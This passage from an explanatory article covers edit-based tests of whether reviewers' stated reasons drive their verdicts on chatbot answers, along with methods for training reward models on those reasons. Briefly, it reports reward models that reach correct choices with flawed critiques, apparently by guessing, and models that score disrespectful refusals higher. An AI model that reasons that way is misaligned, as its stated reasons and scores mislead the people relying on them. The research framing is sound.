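Suppose he now accepts the polite version. To see how strongly that supports his stated reason, imagine 100 reviewers who each gave a reason, and suppose that half of the reasons were operative and that a removal edit flips the verdict 70% of the time when the reason was operative and 20% of the time when it wasn't. Flips in the second group happen because the reviewer's mood changed or because the edit also changed something other than its target.

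The 50 operative reasons produce 35 flips and the other 50 produce 10. A flip therefore raises the chance that the reason was operative from 50% to 35 in 45, or 78%. If the verdict doesn't flip, the chance falls to 15 in 55, or 27%, which is far from ruling it out.

The 78% depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of preferences failed to reappear. If reviewers whose stated reasons were not operative flipped at that rate, the 78% would drop to 69%. If the flip rates stayed at their original values but only a quarter of stated reasons were operative to begin with, a flip would raise the chance that the reason was operative to just 54%.

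More flips from the same person help a lot if they come from different answers. Say the reviewer has called five answers condescending, and he accepts four of them after a removal edit. Under the original assumptions, that raises the probability that condescension is his real reason from 50% to 98%. The calculation treats the five verdicts as independent and assumes that condescension drives either all his complaints of this kind or none of them. By the third polite rewrite, he may also have worked out what the developers are testing. Giving some answers a placebo edit instead, in random order, makes that harder to guess and shows how often he flips when the condescension stays.

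### Removing two faults together

The panel can also fail to notice a real cause. Suppose the chatbot has given a second answer, to a different medical question, that is also condescending and also leaves its advice to the end. Four new panels of 100 produce these invented results:

| Version of the second answer | Rejected by (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Placebo edit, both faults present | 62 |
| Condescension removed | 58 |
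| Advice moved to the top | 57 |
| Both faults removed | 25 |

Removing both faults cuts rejections by 37 points, but removing only one cuts them by 4 or 5 points. With panels this size, neither of the smaller falls is distinguishable from zero, so a team that only tested each fault separately would probably conclude that the reviewers who complained about condescension were rationalizing. If the two effects added up, the version without either fault would have had 53 rejections instead of 25. This gap of 28 points has an interval of about 9 to 47, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

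The pattern suggests overdetermination, so the developers should fix both faults together.

The placebo has to match the larger edit here. An editor can reword the condescending lines and also move some other paragraph, so that the placebo text is just as rearranged.

The number of versions needed to test every combination doubles with each added fault. Two faults need four versions and five need 32, which takes 160 hours with 100 reviewers per version. A faster plan starts by removing every suspected fault at once. If rejections don't change, either the suspected faults don't matter or an unnoticed fault is enough by itself to cause them. If rejections fall, the editor makes versions with only one fault put back in each, to see which faults raise rejections on their own. For five faults, this plan takes seven versions, including the placebo, and 35 hours. It can miss a pair of faults that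 bother reviewers only in combination.

### Reasons that are hard to edit

"Condescending" became testable once the reviewer had marked two lines, but some complaints stay too vague to test. A list of specific faults can help reviewers sharpen them. Wang and colleagues' annotators could tick boxes such as "Key information is missing" or "Contains repetitions", which show an editor roughly what to change. But a list covers only the faults its writers thought of. None of their boxes covers condescension, and the annotators had instructions to skip requests for medical advice. Reviewers should therefore write their complaint in their own words before they see any boxes.

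If the man can say only that the answer "feels off", the developers can ask him what he would change, or write several edits that each test one possible meaning. Each extra meaning needs at least a removal edit and perhaps its own placebo, and each version takes five hours. If one of the edits has an effect, that would support the meaning it tests, but after enough attempts one edit will seem to work by chance.

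Other features are clear but can't be changed alone. Shortening a six-paragraph answer, for example, also removes content. Of the approaches to compound treatments that Yang and colleagues describe, trying several wordings is the most practical here. One short version could drop the explanation of kidney damage and another the list of warning signs. If both get fewer rejections, length is the likely reason, and if only one does, the reader may have disliked the passage it left out. Splitting the 100 reviewers between the two versions costs nothing extra, but with 50 each, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more could be distinguished from chance.

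Large edits are also harder to match with a placebo. When Yang and colleagues' paraphrasing model couldn't match the size of an edit, they kept its closest attempt that did not exceed the target. That suited their study because an oversized placebo could not then explain a null result. For developers who hope to confirm a reason, a placebo that is too small is the greater risk.

A few complaints can't be tested by editing. If a reviewer says the chatbot should have refused to answer, the developers can't remove the fault without removing the whole answer. They can compare the answer with a refusal, but the two texts will differ in almost everything.

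An edit can also damage the answer. Suppose the reviewer finds the sentence about what kidneys do patronizing, and the editor deletes it. If the next sentence relied on it, the answer is now confusing, and people who would have welcomed the change reject the answer for a new reason. An easy way to check for this is to score the edited answer with the original objective. The unedited answer scored near the top for accuracy and completeness, so a lower score suggests that the edit removed some content. Panel comments that mention confusion only after the edit are another warning sign. Target checks and a belief check are still necessary, because a reader may find the edited answer clear but just as patronizing.

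### What to settle before the first verdict

The reviewers shouldn't know that the answer has been edited or that the test is about its tone. A computer should assign the versions at random, and whoever decides which reviewers to exclude shouldn't know which version each reviewer read. Otherwise, they could easily find a reason to exclude a careless-looking reviewer who rejected the polite version.

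Rules for cleaning ordinary annotation data can distort the result of this test. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations of each item that agreed most and discarded items with large disagreements. This makes sense when the aim is one reliable label. But the ibuprofen test measures the share of people who disagree, so discarding the minority would turn rejection rates of 62% and 40% into 100% and 0%.

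The developers also need to know that people wrote the verdicts, because if reviewers consult chatbots, the developers are overpaying for AI judgments. Shvets cites a 2023 study in which 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task. Wang and colleagues banned such tools, and Wu disabled copying and pasting, but neither measure fully prevents their use.

The last decision is how to analyze the data. The same invented data give three defensible figures for the effect of removing the condescension: 30 points compared with the original, 22 compared with the placebo, and 26 compared with the two pooled, which someone could argue is reasonable because they hardly differ. The six versions also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and anyone who checks them all has a good chance of finding a significant difference by luck. Adding reviewers in batches and stopping as soon as the result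 becomes significant also makes a false positive more likely.

Before collecting any verdicts, the developers should write down the main comparison (the removal edit against its placebo), how many people will judge each version, whom they will exclude, and what they will do about the objective if the interval includes zero. They can still explore the data afterwards. Shvets noticed one pattern while looking through the expert's labels, designed a test for it later, and called that analysis exploratory. If the developers notice that older readers minded the condescension more, they can also report that as exploratory and recruit a new panel to check it.

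## Training reward models on stated reasons

Developers often collect far more reasons than they could afford to test. The smallest panel for the ibuprofen answer cost about $132. At that price, testing one reason for each of the roughly 40,000 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference dataset would cost over $5 million. Developers instead count the reasons or use them to train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers.

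Each HelpSteer3 annotator picks the better of two answers, says how much better it is and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines tell annotators to avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that". An annotator who vaguely dislikes an answer therefore has to give a specific reason, whether or not it influenced the choice.

Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords linked to five qualities. They found keywords for coherence in 49.5% of them, correctness in 49.4%, verbosity in 31.2%, helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. The search is rough. For example, "understand" is a keyword for correctness, so calling an answer "easy to understand" counts as a comment on its correctness.

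The counts also depend on how much people write and what instructions they are given. Annotators for an earlier collection, HelpSteer2, wrote justifications more than twice as long, and 67.7% of those contained a word about correctness. Mentions of verbosity were more common for code, probably because the guidelines told those annotators to check whether the code had enough comments.

Even a perfect count would not show which qualities determined the annotators' choices. Under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, yet almost a third of justifications contain words such as "concise" or "detailed". Length may have swayed those annotators, or they may have been describing an answer they preferred for its accuracy. Others may have favoured short answers but not mentioned length because the guidelines discouraged it as a reason. The counts are therefore most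 useful for choosing which features to edit first.

### Rewarding a model for giving the same reasons

Some reward models write a critique before they choose an answer. Developers usually train them by rewarding the right choice, which a model can reach by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. They added a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as the HelpSteer3 annotators.

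Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a stricter rule. They split each human justification into separate points and multiplied two scores:

reward = (match with the human reasons) × (1 if the choice is right, 0 if it is wrong)

In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini chose the same answer as the human expert. But o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the rejected answer never named the game, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised emojis and formatting.

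Training with this reward raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on one test of reward models and 7 on another, compared with rewarding the choice alone. These gains are good evidence that human reasons contain useful information, but they don't show that the reasons caused the annotators' choices. A justification that points out a real error can teach a model to look for such errors even if the annotator preferred the other answer for its tone.

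Both methods treat the reasons humans give as correct. If the ibuprofen reviewer rejected the answer because its advice came late but wrote "condescending", a model would lose reward for identifying the real cause.

### Crome and its list of qualities

Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trains a reward model on edited answers. Its edits resemble removal and addition edits, but a language model decides what to change:

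1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Srivastava and colleagues call these causal attributes.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and leave the rest alone. The training data then label the better version as preferred.
3. To make neutral pairs, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Two answers about ibuprofen, for example, might appear under a question about repotting a fern.
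4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Training pushes this probability towards 1 when the first answer is the better version, and towards 0.5 for a neutral pair. Neither ibuprofen answer helps someone repot a fern, so a model that scores one higher must be responding to something else, such as its length. The researchers also tried making neutral pairs by paraphrasing, but warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change a quality that matters. A placebo edit may also change such a quality by accident.

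On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, one 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with a competing method and 87.8% with Crome. Some of this gain may reflect quirks of the test. Wang and colleagues point out that RewardBench's preferred answers to maths questions are formatted differently from the rejected ones, so a model can pick the right answer by its layout. A second test, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text, is more relevant to Crome's purpose. The Crome model did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in that test.

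Crome labels its edited answers by rule, without asking people which version they prefer, and its original preferences came from the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 annotated. Its results therefore don't show that the listed qualities cause people's verdicts. Crome calls these qualities "causal" on the assumption that they ought to determine how good an answer is.

The assumption matters most for qualities missing from the list. If Gemini doesn't list respect for the user, Crome makes no pairs that teach the model to prefer a polite answer. It may even teach the model to ignore politeness, because some neutral pairs, which are labelled as ties, will contain one polite answer and one condescending one.

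Developers could test the labels by showing a sample of the edited pairs to a fresh panel. This check is most important for the pairs left after the fourth step, because the filter keeps a pair when an ordinary reward model disagrees with its label, whether the model or the label is wrong.

### ReCouPLe and the reason a person gives

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method for training robot reward models that takes the causal attribute from the person's own explanation. In the central example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always red and the smaller one blue. People's preferences between movements don't show whether size or colour matters, so a reward model trained only on those preferences may fail when the colours are swapped. The reason "the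 cube is larger" should identify size as the attribute that matters.

The method represents a movement as a list of numbers, φ, and the reason as another list, ψ. It then splits φ into two parts:

- reason part = (φ · ψ ÷ |ψ|²) × ψ
- remainder = φ − reason part

In a toy version, suppose the first number represents size, the second represents colour, and a movement's score is their sum. Picking up the large red cube is (3, 4) and picking up the small blue cube is (1, 1). The reason points along the first number, so the reason parts contribute 3 and 1 to the scores, and the remainders contribute 4 and 1.

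Training makes the reason parts alone predict the preference. It also penalizes the squared difference between the remainders, here (4 − 1)² = 9, which pushes colour to add about the same amount to both scores. A looser version lets the remainders differ, as long as the reason parts differ more. In the real system, no single number stands for size or colour, so the model has to learn a representation in which the reason part can be separated from the remainder.

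Hwang and colleagues trained models on two tasks, picking up and placing the larger cube, and then swapped the colours. Every method had scored at least 94% before the swap.

| Training method | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reason as an extra thing to predict | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equal remainders | 82.0% | 94.0% |
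| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Adding the reason to the training hardly helped on its own. The improvement came from preventing the other features from explaining the preference, and it did not occur in every case. When the researchers trained on four tasks, the version with equal remainders did slightly worse at pulling the cube than training on preferences alone.

A program generated these preferences and reasons. It marked the movement with the larger cube as preferred and gave the same true reason for every pair. In a second set of tasks, it picked the reason at random from the parts of a known scoring formula, favouring the parts that had contributed most to the preference. The experiments therefore show what the method can do when the stated reason nearly always contributed to the preference. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons given by people may be less reliable.

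A false reason could do more harm than no reason. If someone prefers a cube because it is red but says "the cube is larger", ReCouPLe would train the model to ignore colour. With the ibuprofen answer, it would attribute the rejection to condescension and treat the position of the advice as irrelevant. The same problem arises when two faults were each enough to cause the rejection and the reviewer truthfully names one, because the method suppresses the other.

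Developers could therefore test the common kinds of reason first and give only those that pass to ReCouPLe, which doesn't need a reason for every preference. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, the version with equal remainders still scored 78.3% at picking up the cube after the colours were swapped. But a quarter might not be enough for chatbot answers, because their reviewers have many more reasons than the one in the cube task.

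### Checking what the reward model responds to

After training, developers can run an edit test on the reward model itself. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and used GPT-4o to make the preferred one worse, or the other one better, on one of 15 attributes. They then recorded whether the reward model's preference flipped.

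In their illustration, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" to a vague suggestion about reading a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" makes the advice less helpful but doesn't change the preference. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" reverses it. In this example, the preference depends more on harmlessness than on that detail about what to revise.

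Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models on three datasets. On the dataset about harmful requests, the only model trained on such data was the most sensitive to harmfulness, which suggests the method can detect a real difference.

Flips from targeted edits need a baseline, though. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 15 random rewrites of each answer. On two of the three datasets, random rewrites of the preferred answer produced at least one flip in slightly more comparisons than targeted edits did. A flip after making the preferred answer worse is therefore weak evidence about the edited attribute. The difference was much clearer when the targeted edits improved the other answer. In one dataset, they produced a flip in 98% of comparisons, against 23% for random rewrites. Reber and colleagues' round-trip rewrites could provide a closer baseline.

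A result directly relevant to condescension comes from an example about betting on dog fights, where a reward model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. Two larger models also gave higher scores to some disrespectful versions.

Jiang and colleagues recorded only the reward models' preferences, so their flip rates don't show whether a model responds as people do. The developers of the ibuprofen chatbot could make that comparison, because they already have a panel's verdicts on each version. The panel rejected the polite version less often than the version with the placebo edit. If the reward model scores the two about equally, its scores don't reflect something that mattered to the panel.

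### When none of the stated reasons moves the verdict

Sometimes reviewers keep rejecting outputs after developers have edited out every fault they named. The reviewers may be responding to something they can't put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of people's preferences that written criteria miss. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes for jokes, decisions on research papers and prizes for stories, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks.

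For each task, they compared two models. One saw only how a text scored on a set of written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer, and on simple computer checks. The other also read the text. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

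share captured = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC with full text − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the figures were 0.665 and 0.792. Their margins above 0.5 are 0.165 and 0.292, so the criteria accounted for about 57% of the larger margin.

The criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more than these field-wide figures. On mathematics tasks, for example, the criteria missed between 8% and 26%. Humour was easier to capture than the researchers had expected, and criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on one joke forum.

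The gap could simply mean that the researchers had not found enough criteria. They used several automatic methods to propose criteria in rounds, and estimated what further searching would add:

value of missing criteria ≈ gain from the last round × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

Here μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. If a round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, the estimate would be 0.001, far too little to close the gap for stories. The estimate assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first, so it could miss a rare but important one.

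Spangher and colleagues' results are predictive evidence, because the researchers did not edit texts and ask for new verdicts. A criterion can predict success without causing it if good writers happen to do both what the criterion describes and what readers like. The full-text model's advantage may also come from features that accompany success without causing it. The researchers tried to remove such features, and the model's AUC for stories fell towards 0.73 as they controlled for more. The size of its advantage therefore depends partly on which features they counted as irrelevant.

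The criteria also did not come from the people who made the judgments, so the 43% is not the share of readers who gave false explanations. But the figure makes it plausible that some reviewers will still reject an output after every edit their written complaint suggests, especially in fields like fiction.

Developers should keep those verdicts even if no reason for them passes a test. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, when the two models disagreed about which answer users had accepted, the full-text model was right 1.4 times as often as the criteria model. For citations of research papers, the ratio was 4.4. A reward model trained on whole answers may learn some of what reviewers can't explain.

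The unexplained part can also suggest new edits. Two people read stories, articles and other texts that the full-text model rated much higher than the criteria model did, and they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. An editor could add a twist to one story and leave another without one, though it would be hard to add the twist without changing much else.

### Adding, revising or dropping a criterion

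Developers can use an edit test to find out whether a feature affects verdicts, but they also have to decide whether it should. They need to consider both when choosing the value dimensions in the objective.

| | They think it is a good reason | They think it is a bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The edit changes verdicts** | Add the criterion | Leave it out and keep the bias out of the training data |
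| **The edit changes nothing** | Add it only on its merits, without expecting fewer rejections | Leave it out, or drop it if it is already there |

In the ibuprofen test, removing the condescension lowered rejections from 62% to 40%. Respect for patients is also a good reason to reject an answer, so the developers have grounds to add a criterion against condescension. After retraining, they should have a new panel review similar answers. If the panel still rejects about 62% of them, and the answers still sound condescending, the criterion probably needs revising. It may penalize rude words but miss a sneer such as "if you had read the packet".

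A criterion also needs revising if the test suggests that a different feature caused the rejection. Suppose people stop calling the answer condescending when the advice is moved to the top, but not when the two lines are rewritten. The developers should then add a criterion for giving the advice early. They should not drop a criterion just because a result is uncertain.

Some reasons belong in the objective even if they fail the test. Suppose a clinician rejects an answer because the maximum dose of ibuprofen it gives is too high, but correcting the number doesn't change the verdicts of a panel of ordinary readers, few of whom know the right dose. The objective should still penalize the error, since following the advice could harm a patient.

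Some reasons pass the test but still should not be used to train a reward model. Suppose reviewers reject an answer written in Indian English as "unprofessional". An editor changes "kindly do the needful" to "please take care of this", and the rejection rate is 20 percentage points lower than after a placebo edit. The stated reason did affect the reviewers' decisions, but a criterion based on it would penalize a way of writing that many patients use themselves.

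A reward model trained on the reviewers' verdicts can learn the prejudice even if the criterion is left out. ReCouPLe could make this worse by treating "unprofessional" as the feature that should explain the rejection. The developers could instead use Crome's tie label for the pairs they already have of answers that differ only in dialect, and train the reward model to score both versions equally.

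This again requires a value judgment. Spangher and colleagues had a language model make part of that judgment by asking it whether a feature reflected the quality of a work or only its context. For a medical chatbot, people who write in Indian English should have a say in whether "unprofessional" describes a fault in the answer or reflects the reviewer's prejudice.
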